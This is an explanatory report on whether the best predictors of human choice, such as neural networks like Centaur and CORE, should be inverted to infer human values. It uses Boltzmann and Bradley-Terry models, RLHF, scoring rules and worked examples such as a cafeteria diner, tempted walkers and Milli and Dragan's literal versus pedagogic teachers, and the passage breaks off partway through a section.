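# Should the best predictor of human choices be used to infer human values?

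## How values are inferred from choices

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people want from what they choose. A transport planner studies which roads commuters take and estimates how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a toll. A company building a chatbot shows people two answers to the same question, records which one they pick, and trains the chatbot to write more answers like it. Both turn a record of people's choices into numerical estimates of how much those people value each option.

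Inferring people's values from their choices requires an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. People misread menus, get tired and stick with habits, so a single choice doesn't settle which of two options a person values more. The same person will often choose differently between the same two options on different days. Researchers account for this with statistical models of choice, which until recently were mostly short formulas with a few adjustable numbers. Large neural networks now predict human choices better than many of these formulas, which makes it tempting to use the networks to infer values too.

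### Rewards, planners and biases

In machine learning, inferring values from choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and an algorithm learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. The rule for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. There is no obvious rule for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on robots. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem of recovering the reward function from observed behaviour. Economists had been doing something very similar, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s, and the two fields ended up with nearly the same mathematics.

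The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade time against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

A simpler method, imitation learning, copies what people do without modeling why. Inferring the reward behind their choices is harder, but that reward can guide action in situations nobody has demonstrated.

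In this report, the reward is the numerical function that represents what a person values (economists call it utility). The planner is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, with its limits of memory, attention and arithmetic. A bias is a systematic departure from the choices that would best serve the person's own reward. For example, someone who wants to win at chess but keeps overlooking attacks by knights has a bias. An observer who concluded from the lost games that the person likes losing would get the reward wrong.

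A learning system has no direct access to the planner, so it uses an observation model, which is an assumed probability of each choice given a reward. It then inverts this model by searching for rewards that would have made the recorded choices likely.

### The Boltzmann model

The standard observation model in both fields makes the probability of an option rise exponentially with its reward:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta r(a')}}$$

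Here $r(a)$ is the reward of option $a$, the sum runs over every option, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. At $\beta = 0$, all options are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. In between, the person sometimes picks an option with a lower reward, but less often when the gap in reward is larger. Machine learning researchers usually call this the Boltzmann or softmax model, and economists call it multinomial logit.

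Economists derive the formula above by assuming that a person always takes the option that appeals to them most that day. Each option's appeal is its reward plus a random amount that the person feels but the observer can't see. If the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a single hump with a longer tail on the right), the formula gives the exact share of days on which the person chooses each option, with $\beta$ larger when the random amounts vary less. Daniel McFadden developed this approach for one-off choices in 1973. In 1987, John Rust extended it to sequences of choices by replacing $r(a)$ with the action's long-run value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows.

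Machine learning researchers derived the same formula by giving the decision-maker a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, which helps an algorithm explore. Rawat and Rust doubt that this describes people, since it isn't clear why anyone would care how random their own behaviour is. In the economists' original version, the person never makes mistakes, because every choice that looks like one to the observer is the best choice given some passing feeling. Many people nevertheless read the formula as a model of noisy mistakes.

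With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here, so several reward functions can fit the same choices.

### A diner in a cafeteria

A cafeteria serves salad and pasta. Salad is the default: it is on the tray unless the diner asks for pasta. Over many lunches one diner takes the salad 73% of the time. Under a Boltzmann model with no bias, and with $\beta$ set to 1, the two-option formula gives the difference in reward directly:

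$$r(\text{salad}) - r(\text{pasta}) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

Statisticians usually estimate such a number from raw records in one of two ways. One is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward difference that makes the data most probable. Suppose the diner took salad on 73 of 100 lunches. For any reward difference, the model assigns a probability to each lunch choice, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. The likelihood is highest when the predicted share of salads equals the observed share, which again gives a difference of about 1.

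Bayes' rule keeps a probability for every candidate and drops none of them outright. It starts from a prior, the learner's probabilities before it has any data, multiplies each by the likelihood, and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(r \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid r)\,P(r)$$

If the only candidates for the diner are differences of 0, 1 and 2, with equal prior probability, then after ten lunches with seven salads their probabilities are about 25%, 56% and 18%. After a hundred lunches with 73 salads, the middle candidate has a probability of more than 99.9%. Both methods need an observation model, which supplies the term $P(\text{choices} \mid r)$ in Bayes' rule and the whole likelihood in the other method.

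### Training language models on comparisons

The same arithmetic now shapes commercial chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single number, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the foundational preference model for the whole method. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

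$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}$$

where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one. This is maximum likelihood again, with a network in place of the diner's single number; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "logistic regression on reward differences". In the second step, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves. It hasn't escaped the formula: *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats it as maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, with a reward that the language model's own probabilities imply.

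Few people in the field defend the Bradley-Terry formula as a description of human psychology. It implies that preferences are transitive, so that someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that real preferences violate this. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes the model's appeal to its simple loss function. Annotators also work to instructions and under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If the annotator wants a correct answer, this is a bias in the sense defined above, and plain Bradley-Terry has no term for it.

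### Scoring a model of choice

Researchers usually compare models of choice by how much probability each one gives to choices that weren't used to fit it. They set aside some of the data, often all the choices of some participants, and fit the model on the rest. For each set-aside choice, they take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. The average of these logarithms is the held-out log-likelihood. Most papers report the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

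In the diner example, a model that gives salad and pasta 50% each scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whatever the diner orders. A model that gives salad 73%, the rate at which the diner orders it, scores 0.58 on average. No model based only on the diner's overall habits can score lower, because the choices vary from lunch to lunch. A model that gives salad 95% also predicts the more popular dish, but it scores about 0.85, worse than the 50% model, because the penalty is large each time the diner orders pasta. The score therefore favors models whose probabilities match how often people choose each option, which a count of correct guesses would not do.

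Small differences on this scale can matter a good deal. Predictions of most human behaviour cannot score near zero, so it is more useful to compare a score with the lowest achievable one. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling on scales where higher is better.

### The new predictors

Two kinds of flexible model have done well on such tests. Some models of each kind are black-box predictors, which are fitted to predict choices without separate parts for reward and bias.

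Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices on 9,831 problems, each a pair of gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. The previous largest dataset had fewer than 300 problems. Citations often give larger figures for the wider collection because *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) had already presented more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems. Peterson and colleagues trained a series of neural networks on about 9,000 problems at a time and tested them on about 1,000 others. They scored the networks mainly by the squared error in predicting what share of people would choose each gamble, and reported a likelihood-based score in the supplement.

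Their most constrained network followed expected utility theory. It learned a curve for how much people value each sum of money, averaged those values using the stated probabilities, and applied the Boltzmann formula to the results. It predicted the majority's choice in 81.41% of problems. Letting the network also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, raised this to 82.33%. A network that could combine all the information about both gambles in any way reached 84.81%. The pattern is similar in strategic games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a deep network predicted over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games better than the leading theories did.

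The other kind starts from a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into a plain-text dataset called Psych-101, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next response from the transcript so far. On participants it had not trained on, Centaur's negative log-likelihood per response was 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

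Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments outside the collection. In a task where people choose repeatedly among three options with uncertain payoffs, Centaur scored 0.42 (lower is better). The specialised model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from random guessing. The comparison somewhat overstates Centaur's advantage, because the specialised model transferred badly to the new task.

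Work from 2026 has made model size look less important. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on held-out participants. The larger of their models still did clearly better on new experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, released Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting human responses.

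The newest model, CORE, is also by far the smallest, with 452,608 parameters. Binz and Schulz (2026) built it from established ideas about memory and learning in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. Over 597,873 held-out choices from Psych-201, its negative log-likelihood works out to 0.44 per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur, and it did better in 47 of 62 studies. Some of that margin probably arises because CORE was trained on other sessions from all 62 studies, while Centaur was trained only on the experiments in the older collection. Even so, CORE also beat an ordinary neural network of matched configuration in every study. Binz and Schulz place it between classical cognitive models and black boxes because people can interpret its principles but not its computations.

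*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls all of these forward models because they predict what a person will do in a given situation. The paper notes that an engineer who wants a forward model may be tempted to train an off-the-shelf method on a large dataset, and later evidence suggests that this often works. A value learner has to run a model in the other direction, inferring what a person wants from what they did. Most reward learning from human comparisons still inverts the Boltzmann formula, which leaves predictable patterns in people's choices unexplained. The question is whether a value learner should keep using that formula or instead invert whichever model predicts those choices best.

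## The argument for adopting the most predictive model

Much current research already favours the best predictor. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes the predominant way of aligning frontier AI systems as training large statistical models to predict human choices. Other researchers keep a simple formula but look for one that fits people better. For example, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites the assumption that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its regret, roughly how far it falls short of the best available, rather than by its total reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the hope behind such work, which is that if better models of people reliably lead to more accurate rewards, improving them will make AI systems more aligned with what people want.

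### The four premises

Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. For any reward a person might have, there is a true probability of each choice they could make, and the right observation model is the one closest to those probabilities.
2. A model's score on held-out choices measures how close it is.
3. A closer observation model gives a more accurate reward when the learner inverts it.
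4. A reward that is accurate in the situations where the learner gathered its data stays accurate in the situations where the learner will act.

A learner should therefore adopt the observation model with the highest predictive accuracy, meaning the best score on held-out data. This is the argument from predictive accuracy.

The argument is appealing partly because it doesn't require people to be rational. If annotators reward confident wrong answers, a good enough predictor will learn to predict this, even if psychologists haven't identified the bias. The argument also gives researchers with different theories of bias a way to settle disputes. Since they can't observe anyone's true reward, they can instead compare how well their theories predict the same choices.

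Critics have challenged every premise. Some economists challenge premise 1 because they doubt that people have a settled reward for their choices to depend on. Defenders of simple models also challenge it, because they deny that the closest model is always the right one to use. Critics of premise 2 argue that a record of choices can't show how those choices depend on reward. Critics of premise 3 argue that different rewards can produce the same predictions, and that a black-box predictor contains no separate reward to recover. Critics of premise 4 doubt that people will behave the same way once their situation changes.

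### Why the log score measures closeness

Premise 2 rests on well-established statistics. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score has this property, unlike a count of correct guesses.

Suppose the cafeteria diner's true probability of taking the salad is 0.73. A model that gives salad a probability of $q$ has an expected log score of $0.73 \ln q + 0.27 \ln(1-q)$, which is highest at exactly $q = 0.73$. The amount by which any other model falls short is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

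$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the true probability of choice $a$ and $q(a)$ is the model's. For each choice, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's, then averages these logarithms, weighting each choice by how often it happens. The result is zero if the model matches the true probabilities exactly and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the result, so the divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a choice people sometimes make.

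For the diner, a model that gives each dish 50% has a divergence of 0.11, and a model that gives salad 95% has a divergence of 0.26. Even small divergences add up over a long record. If the diner chooses salad at 73 of 100 lunches, that record is about 59,000 times as likely under the true probability as under the 50% model.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real people, so nobody can calculate the divergence directly. Fortunately, comparing models doesn't require it:

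$$\text{expected log score of } q = \text{expected log score of } p - D(p \,\|\, q)$$

The lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) point out that the first term on the right is the same for every model, so ranking models by expected log score also ranks them by closeness to the truth. Centaur's lead of 0.12 per response over the specialised psychological models therefore means it was closer to the true probabilities by about that much on average. How far Centaur and the specialised models are from the truth is unknown.

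### What maximum likelihood finds

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters with the best average log score on the data. As the data grow, that average approaches the expected score, which is highest for the true distribution. If the model family contains the true process and no other parameters give the same probabilities, the estimate therefore converges to the true parameters. For a value learner, the reward is one of those parameters, so the learner would find the right reward if its model family included the right planner and it observed enough choices.

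Statisticians call a model family misspecified if it doesn't contain the process that produced the data. Any short formula for human choice is almost certainly misspecified. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) built on earlier work by Robert Berk and Peter Huber to show that even then, under fairly general conditions, the estimate converges to the member of the family with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The equation above shows why. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) notes that the truth's own score doesn't depend on the parameters, so the parameters that maximise the expected score also minimise the divergence.

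This limit is usually called the pseudo-true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, stresses that the fitting procedure actually estimates this value, and warns that this can be dangerous if the scientist wanted some other quantity.

White's result is encouraging for anyone who fits models to predict. Even if the model family is wrong, the estimates converge to its best approximation of the truth, and enlarging the family can only bring that approximation closer. A large neural network takes this enlargement about as far as it can go. But White cautioned that the limit of the estimates may not equal the parameter the researcher cares about.

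The diner example shows how this can fail. Suppose the diner's choices now involve no bias, and the diner takes salad on 90% of warm days and 56% of cold days, with equal numbers of each. The overall rate is still 73%, so if a Boltzmann model assumes the same reward difference every day, its estimate of that difference will still converge to about 1. The true differences are 2.2 on warm days and 0.24 on cold days, so the estimate is wrong for both and also differs from their average of 1.22.

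When the weather is added to the model, the learner recovers both reward differences, and the average negative log-likelihood falls from 0.58 to 0.51. Prediction and inference improve together, as premise 3 implies. But the improvement in the inferred reward depended on adding the right variable, and in this example the warm and cold days differ only in what the diner values.

### The walker and the doughnut shop

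*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is an early demonstration that modelling people's planning more realistically can correct the reward inferred from their choices. In its simulations, people walk through a small grid neighbourhood to find somewhere to eat. The neighbourhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same doughnut shop.

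One walker, Alice, takes the shortest path to the café but goes into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. Her route is hard to explain if she plans well, because the other branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café she should have kept walking. A learner who assumes that people plan optimally apart from random noise has to conclude that Alice's choices are very noisy.

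Evans and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps in the future counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 counts for $3.44 and the $100 for $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they take the $100.

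The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and the doughnut 6, and she starts six steps from the café and four from the doughnut shop. With $k = 1$ per step, the café counts for 1.43 at first and the doughnut for 1.2, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for its full 6, while the café, still two steps away, counts for only 3.3. She goes in, even though the café is worth more to her.

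Alice is what economists call naive, because she plans as though her future self will weigh things the way she does now. Beth, another walker with similar preferences, is sophisticated. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their formulas differ only in how they simulate their own later choices. Alice keeps counting delays from the present, while Beth resets the delay to zero at each future step, as will really happen when she gets there.

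The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer the rewards, the walker's beliefs about which shops are open, the amount of noise, the discount rate, and whether the walker is naive or sophisticated, all together. It infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for the café, but not much more, because she didn't resist the doughnut.

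The models differed most clearly on three walks by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by Beth's longer route. A learner without time inconsistency in its model infers that this person prefers doughnuts. It has to treat the trip to the café as noise, which also makes its predictions of future choices vague. The learner with time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. This is only slightly above one half, and it depends partly on the prior, rising if high noise is assumed to be less likely at the start.

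### Comparing the model with human judges

The walkers were simulated, so Evans and colleagues could not ask them what they wanted. Instead, the researchers compared the learner's conclusions with those of human volunteers, assuming that people are good at judging each other's preferences in familiar situations.

In the three-walk test, 54% of 50 volunteers thought the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The volunteers didn't just count visits and pick the doughnut shop, but their answers only weakly support the conclusion that the person preferred the café.

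In two other experiments, people explained single walks. In one, 120 volunteers who had already seen two walks that suggested a liking for the café rated explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it highest. In the other, 71 volunteers without that background wrote their own explanations. Their three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the model's, but temptation ranked below simpler explanations, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or liking the second one better. A single walk left the reward quite uncertain, and what people knew beforehand strongly influenced which reward they inferred.

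Evans and colleagues say that future work should find a better standard than human judgement. They also warn that a model could predict a person's behaviour well yet fail to identify what they value, as with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. This warning is in tension with the argument from predictive accuracy.

### Errors with a direction

Modeling mistakes as random noise fails in these cases because noise doesn't favor one direction of error over the other. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep working towards a deadline and then misses it. With a noisy-rational model, we can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If we know that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, we can infer that the student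 probably wanted to finish earlier.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar problem in a post on the Alignment Forum. A person has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last possible day. After the person has waited six days, a learner that assumes optimal planning plus noise is very confident that the person doesn't care enough about the paper to justify the work. When the person finally writes it, the learner's estimate of how much they care jumps back to roughly where it started, because the whole sequence now looks like noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

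These examples show that a model with the right bias can do better than one without it, but they don't show that searching for the best predictor will find that bias, since the researchers put it in by hand. Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, come closer to testing this with human data. They modelled people as planning with a limited budget of computation. Their model matched or beat Boltzmann models at inferring goals from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill, which suggests that a hidden quantity in a predictive model can correspond to something real. But the budget is part of the planner, so this is only indirect evidence about rewards. Hong and colleagues support premise 3 with a proof that, under certain conditions, there is a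 limit to how much an error in the model can distort the inferred reward.

### Why learn a reward at all

Hong and colleagues say the reason to infer a reward, instead of just copying behaviour, is that designers often don't know where a system will have to act. In their slides, Evans and colleagues make the same point, describing the reward as an "enduring cause" of behaviour and the behaviour as a "contingent" effect.

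If the doughnut shop moves across town, Alice's old route is a poor guide to where she will eat, but her liking for the café presumably stays the same. A navigation system that had learned her reward could send her down a street without a doughnut shop. Premise 4 generalises from cases like this one. Evans and colleagues compared the inferred preferences with human judgements, but they didn't test the premise by using those preferences to choose a route for Alice in a new neighbourhood.

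## Predicting choices and inferring rewards are different tasks

Premise 2 treats a model's score on held-out choices as a measure of how close the model is to the true probability of each choice given the person's reward. A researcher needs to know the reward to calculate that score. Even assuming for now that the researcher knows it, a value learner still has to use the model to infer an unknown reward from an observed choice. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, showed that one model can be better than another at predicting choices but worse at inferring rewards.

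### Two scores for the same model

Milli and Dragan start from a dataset of pairs, each made up of a known reward $r_i$ and some behaviour $x_i$ by a person with that reward. The predictive likelihood of an observation model $m(x \mid r)$ is the probability it gives to all the recorded behaviour when the rewards are known:

$$\prod_i m(x_i \mid r_i)$$

Its inferential likelihood is the probability that Bayes' rule gives to the true rewards when only the behaviour is known:

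$$\prod_i \frac{m(x_i \mid r_i)\,p(r_i)}{\sum_{r} m(x_i \mid r)\,p(r)}$$

Here $p(r)$ is the prior. The sum in the denominator is the probability that the model gives to the behaviour before anyone knows the reward, which can be written $m(x)$. The whole fraction is the learner's probability for the true reward after seeing the behaviour, or $m(r \mid x)$. Rearranging the fraction and taking logarithms gives, for each observation:

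$$\log m(x \mid r) = \log m(r \mid x) + \log m(x) - \log p(r)$$

The last term is the same for every model, so a model's predictive score is its inferential score, plus a score for predicting behaviour in general, plus a constant. A model can raise the middle term by capturing any regularity in behaviour, including ones unrelated to reward. If the middle term rises by more than the first one falls, the model predicts choices better but infers rewards worse.

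### Speed and direction

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely rewards. They move fast 90% of the time under either reward. They go left 80% of the time under the first reward and 20% under the second. Speed and direction are independent under each reward.

Model A contains only the speed pattern and treats left and right as equally likely. Model B contains only the direction pattern and treats fast and slow as equally likely. The average log scores per choice for Model A, Model B and a model that contains both patterns are below. Scores closer to zero are better.

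| Model | Predicting the choice | Inferring the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: speed only | −1.018 | −0.693 |
| B: direction only | −1.194 | −0.500 |
| Both patterns | −0.825 | −0.500 |

Model A predicts better than Model B. Over 100 choices, it typically assigns the observed choices a probability about 40 million times as high as Model B does. But a learner that uses Model A to infer rewards never moves from its prior, because Model A gives every choice a probability of one half (a log-likelihood of −0.693) under either reward. Suppose a learner starts at even odds and sees ten choices, eight of them to the left. Using Model B, it would put the odds at 4,096 to 1 in favor of the first reward, while using Model A it would stay at 1 to 1.

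Compared with a model that treats all four combinations as equally likely, the speed pattern adds 0.368 to the predictive score and the direction pattern adds 0.193. A more regular pattern adds more to the score, whether or not it reveals the reward. In the earlier diner example, adding the weather improved both prediction and inference because the weather changed what the diner valued. Speed has no such connection to the reward here.

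The model in the bottom row of the table, which includes both patterns, is the true one, and no model can beat it on either score if the learner's prior is also right. The two scores can rank models differently only when all the candidates leave something out, as every existing model of human choice does, or when the prior is wrong.

### A perfect predictor with the wrong prior

Milli and Dragan's proof uses nine observations. Three come from people with reward $r_1$, who produced behaviour $x_1$ twice and $x_2$ once. The other six come from people with reward $r_2$, who produced $x_2$ twice and $x_3$ four times. For $r_1$, both models give $x_1$ a probability of 2/3 and $x_2$ a probability of 1/3. For $r_2$, the first model gives $x_2$ a probability of 1/3 and $x_3$ a probability of 2/3, and the second model swaps these.

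The first model's predictive likelihood is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, four times the second model's $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$. For inference, only the three cases of $x_2$ matter, because under both models $x_1$ can only come from $r_1$ and $x_3$ only from $r_2$. With equal prior probabilities, the first model leaves the learner at 1/2 each time it sees $x_2$, for an inferential likelihood of 1/8. The second model gives 1/3 to $r_1$ and 2/3 to $r_2$. Since one of the three cases came from $r_1$ and two from $r_2$, its inferential likelihood is $(1/3)(2/3)^2 = 4/27$, which is higher than 1/8. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would make the second model worse and contradict the claim. The correct exponent is 2.)

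The first model predicts as well as these data allow, since its probabilities exactly match how often each behaviour occurred under each reward. It does worse at inference because the learner's prior treats the two rewards as equally likely, although $r_2$ accounts for six of the nine observations. The second model exaggerates how often $r_2$ leads to $x_2$, and that error happens to push the learner back towards $r_2$. If the prior matched the data by giving $r_2$ a probability of 2/3, the first model's inferential likelihood would rise to 4/27, or about 0.148, and the second's would fall to 16/125, or 0.128. The better predictor would then also be better at inference.

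This example and the one about speed and direction describe separate problems. A wrong prior can make even a perfect observation model infer rewards less accurately than a flawed one. This matters because nobody knows how common each reward is among real people. In the speed example, the prior is correct, and the conflict arises because both models are incomplete.

### The same problem in classification

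Statisticians met this difficulty long before anyone considered it in relation to human values. A classifier infers a case's class from its attributes, for example whether a loan applicant is a good or bad risk from their age and income. Inferring the class from the attributes is analogous to inferring a reward from behaviour.

Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt compared two such models in *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (1997). The naive Bayes classifier assumes that the attributes are unrelated once the class is known, which is plainly false of age, education and income. The other model was a more flexible network that could learn connections between any of the variables. The researchers chose this network by how well it described all of the data, with a penalty for complexity. It classified significantly better than naive Bayes on some datasets and worse on others.

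Friedman and colleagues explained the failures with the same decomposition, splitting the likelihood of the data into one term for the class given the attributes and another for the attributes themselves. With more attributes, any particular combination becomes less probable, so the second term grows while the first stays about the same size. A large classification error may then barely affect the overall score. If the comparison carries over, a value learner should be most at risk with rich records of behaviour, where there is a lot to predict and only a little of it depends on reward.

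One remedy is to choose models by their inferential likelihood. Milli and Dragan warn that this makes fitting much harder, because the denominator sums over every possible reward. In *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood*, Grossman and Domingos found a faster approximation for classifiers. They chose which variables to connect by the probability the model assigned to the correct class, and set the parameters by ordinary maximum likelihood. Across 25 benchmark datasets, this gave better class probabilities than naive Bayes. Optimising the parameters for the correct class as well took about a hundred times as long on the smallest datasets and did no better. The computation may therefore be manageable, but the method needs training data labelled with the correct class.

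### Learning from people who are trying to teach

A person who knows that a robot is watching may choose actions because they are informative. Milli and Dragan call such a person pedagogic, and call a person who simply pursues the goal literal. A literal robot assumes everyone is literal, while a pedagogic robot assumes everyone is pedagogic.

In the paper's illustration, a robot must infer from one walk whether grass is allowed, given that pavement always is. When both are allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either, but a pedagogic person takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, should move from even odds to a probability of 2/3 that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, should be certain that grass is forbidden, and this certainty is a mistake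 if the person was literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the literal and pedagogic person, $R_0$ and $R_1$ the literal and pedagogic robot, and $U$ the payoff that person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then:

$$U(R_1,H_1) \ge U(R_0,H_1) \ge U(R_0,H_0) \ge U(R_1,H_0)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

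- $R_1$ is by definition the best response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ can't do better with that person.
- $H_1$ is by definition at least as good as $H_0$ when paired with $R_0$.
- $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better with that person.

The pedagogic robot is the better choice if people teach as its model assumes. But the literal robot's lowest payoff, $U(R_0,H_0)$, is higher than the pedagogic robot's, $U(R_1,H_0)$.

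Milli and Dragan reanalysed a 2016 experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues to see what happens with real people. Sixty people recruited online moved through small grids where reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they also knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's later points would add to their bonus. Each point was worth two cents, so the robot's guess could be compared with a known reward.

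Both models of the person were Boltzmann models, but the pedagogic one added a bonus for moves that raised the probability a literal robot gave to the true reward. Each robot started with equal probabilities for the eight rewards, updated them by Bayes' rule and guessed the most probable one.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, even though the pedagogic model predicted those people's moves better. This second difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the more predictive model made inference worse, only that it brought no visible improvement.

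### Why the better model did not help

The pedagogic robot beat the literal robot when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) also used artificial teachers. With few demonstrations, learners that took teaching into account identified the goal 69.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for learners that did not. The pedagogic robot's trouble with real teachers must therefore come from some difference between those teachers and the model of them.

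Milli and Dragan first suspected that some people in the pedagogic condition weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the pedagogic condition. When simulated people followed the pedagogic model only 70.0% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This can explain only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to "unknown unknowns", which are unidentified ways in which people depart from the model.

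Milli and Dragan also tried to improve the model by using a mixture, in which each move comes from the pedagogic model with probability $\alpha$ and from the literal model otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture predicted the pedagogic group's moves far better than either model alone. But the robot's guesses about the reward were no more accurate when it used the mixture.

Even $\alpha = 0.01$ or $\alpha = 0.99$ predicted far better than the pure models. The log score penalizes a model most heavily for moves to which it gave almost no probability. Mixing in 1% of another model can remove those penalties, and it could easily do so without changing which of the eight rewards is most probable. Much of the gain in prediction may therefore have come from a few odd moves that revealed little about reward, though Milli and Dragan didn't test this directly. Because they scored the robots on whether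 the top guess was right, the mixture could also have improved the robots' probabilities in ways that this measure would miss.

### Cases where the two scores agree

Later work from Dragan's group was more optimistic about better models. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) addressed a known flaw in the Boltzmann model, which is that adding near-copies of an option draws too much probability towards it. When people were shown two equally short routes around an obstacle, 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw the same routes plus two more that closely resembled the right one. The Boltzmann model predicted that the left route's share would fall to 23%, while the paper's model, which discounts similar options, predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

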